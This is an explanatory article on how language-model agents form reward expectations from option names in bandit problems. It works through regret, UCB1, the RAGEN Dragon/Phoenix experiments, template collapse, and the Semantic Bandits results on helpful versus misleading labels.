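# How language-model agents use the names of options to guess rewards in bandit problems

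## What is a bandit problem, and why would an option's name matter?

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. Researchers call the options arms, after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. A gambler facing several machines that look alike but pay differently can find the best one only by playing them. Medical trials were the original application, according to Aleksandrs Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), with treatments as the arms and patients' health as the reward. Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose headlines and advertisements.

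In the standard bandit problem, the gambler's slot machines look alike, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one before trying them. Researchers have since given the same problem to language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. A language model reads a list of named options, or "arms". If one arm is called "Dragon" and the other "Phoenix", the model may expect a higher reward from one of them before it has tried either.

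### Exploration, exploitation and regret

Suppose a farmer has three fields that yield an average of 75, 50 and 25 units a season. The farmer doesn't know which is which, and can plant only one field a season for ten seasons. Planting a field to learn its yield is called exploration, and planting the field that looks best so far is called exploitation. The farmer has to divide the ten seasons between them. A farmer who plants the 50-unit field every season gets a steady harvest but never learns that another field would have yielded 50% more.

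Chance makes the problem harder. Suppose two arms each pay either 1 or 0, the better one paying 1 with probability 0.6 and the worse one with probability 0.4. A rule known as Greedy tries each arm once, then always picks the one with the higher average. If the better arm pays 0 on its first trial and the worse arm pays 1, Greedy never tries the better arm again, because the better arm's average stays at 0 and the worse arm's average stays above 0. This happens in 16% of runs (0.4 × 0.4), however long the runs are. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), use Greedy as their standard example of an algorithm that does not explore.

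The usual measure of success is regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time. Over T rounds, Slivkins defines it as

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) is the average reward of the arm that the agent chose in round t. This total grows with the size of the rewards and the number of rounds, which makes it awkward to compare across experiments. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, a study of how arm names affect language models, therefore divide it by the largest value it could take:

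$$\hat{R}(T) = \frac{R(T)}{T\,(\mu^* - \mu_{\text{worst}})}$$

Normalised regret runs from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst). On the farm, the largest possible regret over ten seasons is 10 × (75 − 25) = 500 units. A farmer who plants each field once loses 0, 25 and 50 units. If harvests do not vary, the farmer then knows the best field and loses nothing more, for a regret of 75 and a normalised regret of 0.15. Picking fields at random gives 0.5 on average. If an agent averages well above 0.5 over many runs, something must be biasing the agent towards the bad arms.

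### How UCB1 chooses

Many algorithms handle the trade-off well, and a common point of comparison is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced. The letters stand for "upper confidence bound". UCB1 tries every arm once, and after that it computes a score for each arm in every round and picks the highest. In the textbook version, with rewards between 0 and 1, the score is

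$$\text{score}(a) = \bar{\mu}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log T}{n(a)}}$$

The first term is the arm's average reward so far. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as n(a), the number of times the algorithm has picked the arm, increases. An arm can score highly because its average reward is high or because the algorithm has hardly tried it, and Slivkins points out that either is a good reason to choose it. With 100 rounds, an arm that has averaged 0.6 over ten tries scores 1.56. An arm that has averaged 0.4 over four tries scores 1.92, so UCB1 picks it despite its lower average. If three more tries leave that average at 0.4, the score drops to 1.55 and UCB1 returns to the first arm.

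UCB1 does not use the arms' names in this calculation. The harvests would be the same whether the fields were called A, B and C or Paradise, Swamp and Landfill. The first choice does not depend on the labels, so neither does the first reward, and each later choice depends only on earlier choices and rewards. Labels could affect the result if a programmer sorted the arms alphabetically to order the first tries or break ties, but shuffling the arms prevents this. UCB1's guarantee does not depend on labels either. With K arms, its expected regret over T rounds grows no faster than a constant times √(K T log T), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as T increases.

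Bandit theory allows for expectations that come before any evidence. Slivkins treats them as "initial information", and one standard form is a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution over the rewards the arms might give. A person writes this prior down as mathematics and can inspect or change it, but nobody writes down the prior a language model uses.

### What a language model reads

To give a bandit problem to a language model, someone has to put it into words, and there are many ways to do so. Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied five parts of the prompt, the text that the model receives:

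- the scenario, which was either pressing buttons or showing advertisements to users;
- the presence or absence of a hint about balancing exploration and exploitation;
- the reward history, as a raw list of rounds or as a count and an average for each arm;
- the form of the answer, a single arm or a set of probabilities;
- whether the model could reason in writing before it answered.

That makes 32 wordings of one mathematical problem. UCB1 would behave identically under all of them, but the behaviour of the 2023 models changed with the wording. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only with a prompt that combined the hint, the summarised history and written reasoning. Those models are long out of date, so their sensitivity to wording matters more now than their scores.

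Austin and colleagues adapted the most successful of these prompts. In their farming version, they tell the model that it is a farmer with three fields, that each field has a fixed but unknown average reward, and that the goal is to maximise the total reward. The prompt then lists, on one line per field, the field's name, the number of times the model has selected it and its average reward so far. For example, a line might contain the name "Rocky Hills", the count 2 and the average 50. The model replies with the name of a field, and a program matches the reply to an arm.

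The name identifies the arm, which any string of characters could do. But the name also has a meaning, so each line of reward data includes information that is not part of the mathematical problem.

A semantic prior is an expectation about an arm's reward that comes from the meaning of the arm's name rather than from observed rewards. The term comes from Austin and colleagues, who trace such expectations to pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. They also apply the term to the influence of the scenario and of negative numbers, but only the narrower sense matters for names.

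Names are helpful when they suggest the true ranking of the arms, misleading when they suggest a false one, and neutral when they suggest none. Whether a name helps depends on its arm, so "Highest" is helpful for the 75-unit field but misleading for the 25-unit field. An experimenter can therefore make a helpful set of names misleading without changing any payoffs. Austin and colleagues do this by swapping the names of the best and worst arms and leaving the middle one unchanged.

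### Kinds of cue

A naming scheme is the kind of name used in an experiment. Austin and colleagues compare four, shown here in their helpful arrangement:

| Kind of cue | Arm paying 75 | Arm paying 50 | Arm paying 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Highest | Intermediate | Lowest |
| Connotation | Phenomenal | Typical | Repulsive |
| World knowledge | Productive Grassland | Rocky Hills | Arid Desert |
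| No relevant meaning | f4tjo5 | 88pdak | 4y11s9 |

When an option's name states its rank, the model hardly has to guess. It only has to understand the name and rely on it, which is reasonable because whoever wrote the prompt presumably chose the label for a reason. The study's full list of labels includes longer forms, such as "Highest Reward", that are close to plain assertions. If a model chooses a bad arm because of such a label, the error could be attributed to a misleading prompt as easily as to bias in the model.

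Connotation gives the model much less information. "Phenomenal" is praise, but a field with that name could be phenomenal for something other than its crops, such as its view. The experimenters drew these names at random from pools of twenty words for each level so that the result wouldn't depend on one adjective.

World knowledge is useful only in combination with the scenario. "Arid Desert" is an unpromising name because the task is to grow something. In the same study's clothing scenario, where the model recommends items to shoppers, a tank top is the best choice in a warm climate and the worst in a cold one, so the model has to combine the name with the weather. Of the three meaningful cues, this one is the most justifiably called knowledge, because deserts do yield less than grassland.

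These kinds overlap. "Productive Grassland" describes a type of land, but "productive" is also a word of praise and nearly a statement of yield, so a model that prefers the name could be responding to any of the three. "Dragon" and "Phoenix" probably belong with connotation, because the lore about these creatures doesn't indicate which slot machine pays better.

An option's letter or place in the list is a different sort of cue. A model might favour option A, or whichever arm comes first, and that would distort its choices without any semantic prior. Austin and colleagues change the order of the arms from run to run, which spreads any preference for the first position across all the arms and so distinguishes it from a preference for a word such as "Phenomenal", which persists wherever the word is listed. Letters can also carry meaning, since an A is a better school grade than a C.

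### Learning from the prompt and learning through the weights

An agent that starts with a wrong expectation can still learn, and a language model can learn from rewards in two different ways. One is in-context learning, in which the model adapts to information in the prompt while its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine how it responds, stay the same. All the learning in the *Semantic Bandits* experiments is of this kind. For example, if the model plants the desert and the desert yields 25, the next prompt includes that result. Because only the prompt has changed, deleting the history would return the model to where it started.

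*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system for training language-model agents, instead has the model learn through changes to its weights. Its bandit prompt gives two names, such as Dragon and Phoenix, states that the payoffs are related to the names, and asks for one choice. The prompt contains no reward history. The model answers many times, each answer earns a reward, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with higher rewards more likely. The next prompt can be identical to the last, but the model's weights have changed.

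The two designs show different things. When the rewards are in the prompt, researchers can watch the model form a guess and then keep or abandon it within a single run of ten rounds. When the rewards change the weights, the prompt contains no record of earlier choices, so researchers have to compare the model before and after training to see what the rewards did. Training can also override a guess without correcting it. A model rewarded for answering "Dragon" may come to produce the word out of habit, whatever it associates with dragons, just as it could learn to produce a meaningless string. The habit then carries over into later prompts, where the payoffs may be different.

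### Three questions in one

Whether names matter to a model involves three questions: whether the model guesses an option's reward from its name, whether the guess is right, and whether the model revises the guess in response to evidence. The model's choices before it has seen any reward help answer the first, provided that the experimenter has ruled out a tendency to choose options at the top of the list. The second depends on the payoffs as much as on the model. To answer the third, the experimenter has to look at what the model chooses after rewards begin to contradict the name.

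A regret score alone combines all three. For example, an agent that always plants the field with the most promising name and never looks at a harvest has a normalised regret of 0 when the names are helpful. That is better than the 0.15 of a careful farmer who tries each field once. If the best and worst labels are swapped, the agent scores 1, while the farmer still scores 0.15. A test with only helpful names would make the agent look like the better learner, even though it learned nothing.

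## Can a model guess from the names alone which option pays more?

The most direct test is to show a model only the names of two options and let it choose once. Wang and colleagues built such a task in April 2025 as one of four training environments in RAGEN, their study of why reinforcement learning succeeds or breaks down for language-model agents. Option names were a small part of the study, so the findings about them are scattered across the main text and several appendices, which don't always agree.

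### A safe arm and a better arm

The Phoenix arm always pays 0.15. The Dragon arm pays 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. Dragon is the better arm over a long run because its average payoff of 0.25 is two-thirds higher than Phoenix's.

In a single comparison, though, Phoenix usually pays more, because it pays 0.15 and Dragon pays 0 three times out of four. After two pulls, Dragon has still paid nothing 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), so Phoenix is still ahead more often than not. Even after seven pulls, Dragon's average is below 0.15 in 44% of cases, because one payout in seven pulls averages only 0.143. The Greedy rule would keep choosing Phoenix in at least three runs out of four.

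Wang and colleagues chose the payoffs because they reasoned that a model with no prior inclination might come to prefer Phoenix, which succeeds more often. A model that associated the name "Dragon" with a rare but large reward could avoid developing that preference.

### The prompt asks for a guess

The prompt states that the payoffs are related to the names, instructs the model to analyse the symbolic meaning of each name, and asks which arm is more likely to give higher rewards on average. RAGEN's documentation page *Bi-Arm Bandit Environment* reproduces the prompt with an extra line at the end, stating that the model has one action left.

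The prompt contains no hint that one arm is riskier than the other, but it does instruct the model to consider the names. Picking Dragon therefore shows that a model can guess from a name when instructed to. Austin and colleagues used rank words and other labels to test whether models rely on names without such an instruction.

Wang and colleagues say the agent must balance exploration and exploitation in this task. But it makes only one choice per prompt, so any exploration has to happen across training. Each round of training uses eight prompts with 16 answers to each, and training lasts up to 200 rounds, so a full run includes 25,600 answers. Most of the experiments use a version of the open model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, which was tiny by 2025 standards.

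### How a reward reaches the weights

One of the two training algorithms in the paper, GRPO, compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. For answer i in a group of G answers with rewards R₁ to R_G, it computes

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

and adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive score become more likely and answers with a negative score less likely. The other algorithm, PPO, compares the reward with an estimate that a second network, the critic, learns during training.

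Suppose that eight of the 16 answers are Dragon and eight are Phoenix, and that Dragon pays out at its expected rate, twice in eight. The mean reward is 0.2. The two winning Dragon answers are 0.8 above the mean, the six losing ones are 0.2 below it, and the Phoenix answers are each 0.05 below it. The Dragon answers sum to +0.4 and the Phoenix answers to −0.4. (Dividing by the standard deviation scales both equally.) The update therefore favours Dragon, even though it makes most of the individual Dragon answers less likely. But in 37% of groups with this eight-eight split, Dragon pays out only once or not at all and Phoenix has the higher average, so training gets to the right arm only by averaging over many groups.

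This arithmetic would be the same if the arm were named f4tjo5 instead of "Dragon". A name's meaning does affect how often the model gives each answer before training starts, and it may affect how the model's answers about *other* names change when training changes the weights.

A model could learn to choose Dragon without weighing risk against reward, although Wang and colleagues describe the trained agent as moving towards "strategic risk-taking". The paper's best bandit scores come from StarPO-S, a version of the training method that by default discards three-quarters of the prompts in each round and keeps those whose answers earned the most varied rewards. In a puzzle like Sokoban, this removes positions that are too easy or too hard to teach anything. In the bandit, Phoenix's reward never varies, so the filter tends to keep prompts with many Dragon answers, especially those where Dragon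 paid unusually well. If each of the eight prompts had eight Dragon answers and eight Phoenix answers, Dragon would pay about 0.43 on average in the two that were kept, well above its true average of 0.25. This training would therefore favour a risky arm even if it were somewhat worse than the safe one.

### A right choice with a wrong reading

The paper prints one bandit answer from the model with 0.5 billion weights and one from a version with 7 billion (7B). Both models chose Dragon and earned a reward of 1. The smaller model's explanation was that Dragon has "a higher symbolic meaning" than Phoenix and so might have more effect on a person's character or fate. This explanation has little to do with rewards.

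The 7B model gave reasons for choosing Dragon. It wrote that dragons are powerful, majestic and long-lived, which could imply rewards that are higher on average and more stable. A phoenix, it wrote, stands for rebirth after destruction, which could imply variable rewards, with a chance of very high ones and a risk of low ones. The model added that this was a guess based on symbolism and that pulling the arms would give better evidence.

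The 7B model ranked the two arms correctly but mixed up which was riskier. Dragon's reward varies, while Phoenix's is the same every time. A random choice between two arms is right half the time, so a correct choice reveals little about how the model understood the names. Its written explanation is a stricter test because it can also be wrong about risk. The reward can't correct the mistake about risk, because it depends only on the final choice. GRPO gives every token (a word or part of a word) in a response the same score, so a false explanation becomes more likely when the choice after it wins.

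The paper and the documentation together contain seven samples of models reasoning about this pair before training had made the answers uniform, or with no training stage stated:

| Sample | Reading of Dragon | Reading of Phoenix | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B model | Greater symbolic meaning | Less symbolic meaning | Dragon |
| 7B model | Powerful, stable, higher average | Variable, possibly very high | Dragon |
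| Before training, first | Patient, strong, reliable | Fast, agile, creative | None shown |
| Before training, second | No specific reading | Higher average | Phoenix |
| Documentation, first | Courage and strength | Hope and renewal | Dragon |
| Documentation, second | Strength, larger rewards | Beauty, more modest rewards | Phoenix |
| Documentation, third | A positive outcome | A negative outcome | Phoenix |

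None of the seven describes Dragon as the riskier arm, and two describe it as the dependable one. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so the table can't show how often models prefer either name. It does show that models don't reliably make the association the designers had in mind. That association may not be obvious to people either. The 7B model's reading arguably fits the myth better than the payoffs do, since a phoenix burns to death and rises from the ashes, which suggests volatility.

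In the last two rows, the model's written reasoning favours Dragon, but the model then answers Phoenix. RAGEN's documentation page puts these samples under the headings "Phoenix Chosen for Renewal" and "Phoenix Chosen for Positivity", yet the model never mentions renewal in the first and suggests in the second that Phoenix might stand for a negative outcome. So the text that a model writes before its choice isn't a reliable record of what produced the choice. A researcher who wants to know how a model interprets a name needs to check that the explanation and the answer agree.

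### Do the lessons carry over to new names?

To check whether training would help with other names, rather than only teach the model to produce the word "Dragon", Wang and colleagues trained a model on arms named Teacher and Engineer and tested it on arms named Librarian and Trader. Engineer and Trader were the risky, higher-reward arms, which matched the associations the researchers considered intuitive. They also ran a condition with these associations reversed. In each condition, they compared a model that reasons in writing before answering with one that answers immediately.

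| | Intuitive payoffs (Trader better) | Reversed payoffs (Librarian better) |
|---|---|---|
| With written reasoning | 100% (256 of 256) | 67.58% (173 of 256) |
| Without written reasoning | 81.25% (208 of 256) | 56.25% (144 of 256) |

The score is the share of answers that name the arm with the higher average reward, regardless of what that arm yields on a particular draw. Choosing at random would give 50%.

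The meaning of the reversed scores depends on whether the researchers trained a model on reversed payoffs or only tested one on them, and the paper is ambiguous about this. The scores don't fit a single model trained on the intuitive payoffs and tested both ways, although the heading "Train on Bandit" above both columns suggests that setup. The prompt contains the names and no rewards, so the model reads the same prompt when the payoffs are reversed. A model that always answers Trader will score 100% when Trader is better and 0% when Librarian is better. Any one model's two scores must therefore add up to about 100%, allowing for some randomness in its answers. Here they add up to 167.58% with reasoning and 137.5% without.

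The length of the reasoning also suggests that the two conditions used different models. After 200 rounds of training, the reasoning averaged 17.6 tokens in the intuitive condition and 30.7 in the reversed one, but a single model reading the same prompts should write about the same amount in both. Wang and colleagues most likely trained a second model with the payoffs reversed, so that Teacher was the better arm, and then tested it with Librarian as the better arm.

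If the program always listed the better arm first, the prompts in the two conditions would differ, and one model could score well on both by favouring the first name. The 100% might then have little to do with the meaning of "Trader". The documentation's three sample prompts all list Dragon first, and the paper doesn't mention changing the order. RAGEN's *Configuration Files*, which documents the system's settings, doesn't settle the question. It shows separate fields for the names of the low and high arms, so reversing a pair is easy, but its only example has Phoenix and Dragon in their usual roles.

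If the model had trained only on the intuitive payoffs, it would have had no information that the rule had changed, and 67.58% on the reversed test would mean that it was failing to apply what it had learned. If it trained on the reversed payoffs, the same figure measures how well it carried a counter-intuitive rule from one pair of professions to another. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model generalise even when names and rewards conflict, which only makes sense if the model trained on the reversed payoffs.

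On that interpretation, the most informative comparison is how often each model chose Trader. With written reasoning, the model trained on intuitive payoffs chose Trader every time, and the model trained on reversed payoffs chose it 32% of the time. Without written reasoning, the figures were 81% and 44%. Neither training run included the word "Trader", so something carried over from Teacher and Engineer, presumably because of the resemblance between the jobs. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that a model can use names to apply experience from one bandit to another.

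With reasoning, the model scored 50 points above chance when the payoffs were intuitive, but less than 18 points above chance when they were reversed. A semantic prior in favour of Trader would produce this gap, since it would help the model in the first case and hinder it in the second. Asking the untrained model to choose between Librarian and Trader would most directly show whether it can guess from the names alone, but the study's tables don't include that score. The paper does compare its trained model with two much larger untrained ones, GPT-4o and a 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5, but only on Sokoban and Frozen Lake.

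### 256 prompts and one pair of names

All 256 prompts ask about Librarian and Trader, so even a score of 256 out of 256 measures only how consistently the model prefers one of those words to the other. We can't infer from it how the model would handle Plumber and Poet. The same limit applies to the 67.58% score. If the model were choosing at random, the standard error on 256 answers would be about 3 percentage points, so 67.58% is more than five standard errors above chance, but only for this pair of words.

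A model that understands nothing about professions but has a strong, arbitrary preference between any two words would score either 0% or 100% on this test, with equal probability. The perfect score therefore counts as a single observation when judging whether a model can read names, and a test needs many pairs to rule out luck. The comparison between the two directions of training is harder to attribute to luck, but the paper gives only one score per condition and doesn't indicate how much it would vary across repeated training runs. A model that has come to give nearly the same answer every time could have settled on either word by chance.

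One pair of names also can't show which association the model picked up. Traders tend to earn more than librarians, their income is less predictable, and their job has a more ambitious image. A model that had learned to choose the better-paid job would give the same answers as one that had learned to choose the riskier job. A pair such as surgeon and street musician would distinguish the two rules. Surgeons have high, steady pay and street musicians have low, unpredictable pay, so the rules would lead to opposite choices.

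### What training did to the reasoning

The small model's responses to Dragon and Phoenix varied before training, as the samples above show, but were almost identical by round 150. One reads "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" and then states that the first action is to go for arm Dragon. Another states an intention to choose Dragon and then repeats it as the result of analysing both arms, although the response contains no analysis.

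Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap: the model repeats whatever phrasing has earned rewards, and its responses lose their variety. Their measurements of average length, in tokens, show the reasoning shrinking over the same period:

| Training round | Intuitive payoffs | Reversed payoffs | Intuitive, no reasoning | Reversed, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
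| 100 | 25.6 | 33.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| 200 | 17.6 | 30.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 |

The columns for models that don't reason still show 12 or 13 tokens, presumably the answer and the markers around it. If the count for the reasoning models also includes these tokens, only about five tokens of reasoning remained in the intuitive condition by round 200.

The decline in written reasoning isn't obviously a failure, because the question is the same every time and the best response is always the same word. Reasoning about dragons earns no more reward than giving the answer alone, so the reward does nothing to preserve the reasoning. Wang and colleagues say more generally that models in their environments fall back on choosing directly when reasoning brings no distinct advantage. Losing the reasoning would hurt performance only when the names changed. Yet in the transfer test with Librarian and Trader, the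 model that reasoned in writing did better than the model that didn't, even though its reasoning was disappearing. The benefit may have come early in training, if writing about what teachers and engineers are like helped the model connect the reward with a type of job and not just with a word. The paper contains no test of this, such as transfer scores from several stages of training.

Reasoning may have stayed longer in the reversed condition because the conflict between names and rewards called for more deliberation, as the paper suggests, or because the model had not settled on an answer. A model that is right two-thirds of the time is still giving both answers, and an unsettled model may write longer and more varied text whether or not that text helps it decide.

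Wang and colleagues looked for early warnings of collapse in the spread of rewards within each group of answers. In the bandit with PPO, the spread was lowest around round 70, the average reward peaked around round 120, and around round 170 the weight updates became so large that recovery was unlikely. Dragon's payoff depends on chance, so a group of only Dragon answers has a standard deviation of about 0.43, while a group of only Phoenix answers has no spread. The low point around round 70 therefore probably marks a period when the model mostly answered Phoenix. This matches Wang and colleagues' description of an agent that first learns to choose the stable reward and later turns to the riskier arm. If so, the rewards first led the model to favour the worse arm, as the payoffs were designed to do, and whatever the name "Dragon" suggested was not enough to prevent this.

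### Reasoning that ignores the names

Short and repetitive reasoning is easy to notice. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a less visible problem, in which a model's reasoning remains varied but stops depending on the prompt. They call it template collapse. Their analysis starts from an identity in information theory:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

X is the prompt and Z is the reasoning that the model writes. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, and H(Z | X) is the variety among responses to the same prompt. The difference between them is the mutual information, I(X;Z), which measures how much a piece of reasoning reveals about the prompt that produced it. Researchers often monitor training with measures of H(Z | X), but that quantity can stay high while the mutual information falls to zero. The model's reasoning then still varies but no longer depends on the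 prompt.

To detect this, the researchers take a piece of reasoning and calculate which prompt in the batch makes it most probable. This usually identifies the correct prompt when the reasoning depends on it, but the success rate drops to chance (1.56% with 64 prompts) when the reasoning is a template. Across their tasks, the best of these measures had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while variety had a slightly negative correlation, between −0.11 and −0.14.

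*RAGEN-2* studies agents that act over several turns, so its results don't automatically apply to a one-choice bandit, but its distinctions help interpret the round-150 responses. When responses vary little, the paper separates compressed reasoning, which is brief but still depends on the prompt, from full collapse, in which the response is the same whatever the prompt contains. "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" is compatible with both. If the model would write the same sentence about Trader when the arms are Librarian and Trader, it is briefly expressing a judgement about the names. If it would write the sentence about whichever arm comes first, the names no longer affect its choice. Training on a single pair can't separate these cases, because the prompts barely differ and the reasoning has little variation to respond to. The test requires a batch with many different pairs of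 names.

The paper's explanation is that when all the answers to a prompt earn similar rewards, the task provides little guidance, and other terms in the training objective dominate, such as those that keep the model close to its starting point. These terms don't depend on the prompt, so they reduce the differences between responses to different prompts. The paper proposes training on the prompts whose rewards vary most, on the assumption that variation means there is something to learn. That assumption can fail in the Dragon bandit. Once every answer in a group is Dragon, the rewards differ only by luck, and the update strengthens whichever phrases happened to come before a win. This may be partly why the explanations drifted towards a stock sentence.

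### How much of this is prior knowledge?

The *RAGEN* paper gives two incompatible accounts of what its bandit measures. In the appendix on environments, Wang and colleagues group the bandit with Sokoban and Frozen Lake as tasks "decoupled from real-world priors", on which even large models do poorly without training. In the next appendix, they report that larger models did much better than smaller ones on the bandit and WebShop, but only marginally better on the other two tasks. They attribute the difference to language priors, since the bandit and WebShop use natural language, which lets a model draw on patterns from pre-training.

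The second account fits the design better. The payoffs are arbitrary numbers, so in that limited sense the task is separate from the real world, but a prompt that instructs the model to analyse symbolic meaning calls for prior knowledge. The better results of larger models don't prove that they used it. A larger model might also learn faster from the same rewards, particularly when the task is a single choice between two words. Wang and colleagues could separate these explanations by replacing Dragon and Phoenix with two random strings and training the small and large models again. If the larger model's lead disappeared, it must have come from the names, and if it remained, the names were not the main cause.

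## What happens when the names are right, and when they are wrong?

When the names are random, a model has only the rewards to go on. Austin and colleagues compared how well models did in that case with how well they did when the names pointed to the best arm and when they pointed to the worst. The payoffs were the same in all three cases.

### Nineteen versions of one bandit

The three arms give rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and the model makes ten choices. In the main experiment, each arm's reward is constant, so one try is enough to find it. But the prompt doesn't mention this. It describes each arm's rewards as draws from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a fixed but unknown mean, so trying an arm twice could be reasonable. The prompt also gives the current turn number and the total number of turns.

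The third scenario, besides the farm and clothing ones, is a plain bandit, whose prompt explicitly describes the task as a three-armed bandit problem. All three scenarios use rank words, sentiment words and random strings as option names. The farm and clothing scenarios also use real-world descriptions, which the plain bandit omits because it has no real-world options to describe. This gives 19 conditions, counting helpful and misleading arrangements separately. Austin and colleagues ran each condition ten times, for 1,900 choices per model.

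Each run used newly drawn sentiment words, random strings and clothing items, but the farm descriptions were always "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert". Other descriptions of land might give different results.

The main text lists short rank labels, such as "Highest", while the appendix lists longer ones, such as "Highest Reward", and it is unclear which the models were given. If they were given the longer labels, the results for misleading rank words partly measure how readily a model acts on a false statement in its instructions.

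Two of the three models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3.1-32B, are open models with 32 billion weights. The third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is a lightweight commercial model.

### The score to beat

The payoffs match those of the careful farmer's three fields, so the largest possible regret is again 500 units. A model that tries each arm once and then stays with the best has a regret of 75 units, for a score of 0.15. UCB1 also scores 0.15.

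UCB1's score depends on the scale of the rewards. If the rewards were rescaled to between 0 and 1, UCB1 with the textbook formula would return to the two poorer arms three more times and score 0.35. With the original rewards, its uncertainty bonus never exceeds about 2 units, which is too small to close a gap of 25, so it tries each arm once and then stays with the best. The reported score of 0.15 suggests that Austin and colleagues used the original rewards. Greedy would also score 0.15 here, because payoffs don't vary and one try of each arm is enough to find the best. Matching this baseline therefore shows that a model will try every arm, but not that it can cope with noisy rewards.

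A model needs some advance information about the arms to average a score below 0.15. Perfect information can improve the score by at most 0.15, while misleading names can worsen it by as much as 0.85.

### The scores

Each pair in this table gives the normalised regret with helpful names, then with misleading names. Random strings have only one score because they have no right or wrong arrangement.

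| Model and names | Plain bandit | Farm | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, rank words | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.03 / 0.71 | 0.01 / 0.90 |
| Qwen3, descriptions | – | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.04 / 0.86 |
| Qwen3, sentiment words | 0.09 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.10 / 0.34 |
| Qwen3, random strings | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| OLMo, rank words | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.03 / 0.91 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| OLMo, descriptions | – | 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.07 / 0.91 |
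| OLMo, sentiment words | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.10 / 0.90 |
| OLMo, random strings | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Gemini, rank words | 0.13 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| Gemini, descriptions | – | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| Gemini, sentiment words | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Gemini, random strings | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the arms have random strings as names, Qwen3 performs almost exactly like UCB1. In the plain bandit, correct rank words lower its score, where lower is better, from 0.16 to 0.00, because it picks the best arm from the start and never tries the others. Swapped rank words raise the score to 0.79, an increase about four times as large as the decrease from correct ones.

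Sentiment words have a weaker effect on Qwen3. Misleading ones raise its score to about 0.3 in all three scenarios, roughly twice the baseline but still much better than choosing at random.

The farm descriptions affected the three models very differently. When "Arid Desert" was the best field, OLMo scored 0.97, Qwen3 0.28 and Gemini 0.15. The names and payoffs were identical for all three models, so the strength of a semantic prior depends on the model and how much it explores, as well as on the name.

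### Perfect and worst-possible scores from the same choices

With rank words in the clothing scenario, OLMo chose the item labelled "Highest" on all 200 turns across its runs, just as the imaginary agent that never looks at a harvest would. It scored 0.00 when the label was right and 1.00 when it was wrong.

Adding the helpful and misleading scores together gives a rough test of whether rewards influence a model at all. Suppose that a model ignores the rewards and gives a share t of its choices to the top-sounding name, m to the middle one and b to the bottom one. A middle arm costs half as much regret as the worst arm, so the two scores are

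$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}m + b\right) + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}m + t\right) = t + m + b = 1$$

A model that tries every arm once and then stays with the best scores 0.15 whether the names are right or wrong, so its two scores sum to 0.30. OLMo's sums range from 0.79 to 1.00 across the eight combinations of scenario and meaningful names, and five are at least 0.98. Qwen3's sums range from 0.74 to 0.91 with rank words, but only from 0.38 to 0.44 with sentiment words. Gemini's sums are at or near 0.30, except for 0.63 with clothing descriptions.

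A model can have a high sum without following the names. OLMo's scores for sentiment words on the farm are 0.43 and 0.55, which add up to 0.98. The two scores are close, so swapping the words made little difference, and neither the words nor the rewards seem to have influenced OLMo much. It usually stayed with one field, trying an average of 1.2 fields per run in the helpful condition and 1.8 in the misleading one.

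Other models also stay with one arm when the names give them no reason to. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between "Planet X" and "Planet Y" over 100 turns, with a 25% chance of gold on each. The models almost always visited X first. At the least random setting, they chose the same planet on at least 80 of the 100 turns in 90% to 97% of runs. The experiment limited each reply to one token, which left no room for written reasoning, so it may exaggerate the habit. But the results suggest that a misleading name can hurt performance by determining which arm the model tries first, and that the model's general tendency not to switch then keeps it there.

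### Who gains and who loses

The effect of a name is easiest to judge against the same model's score with random strings. On the farm, where lower scores are better, OLMo scores 0.47 with random strings, close to the 0.50 expected from picking a field blindly and staying there. Correct rank words lower that score by 0.44, and swapped ones raise it by 0.44. Qwen3 scores 0.15 with random strings. Correct words lower its score by 0.12, and swapped ones raise it by 0.56. Good names therefore help most when a model explores badly. They add little when it explores well, but wrong names can still make its score much worse.

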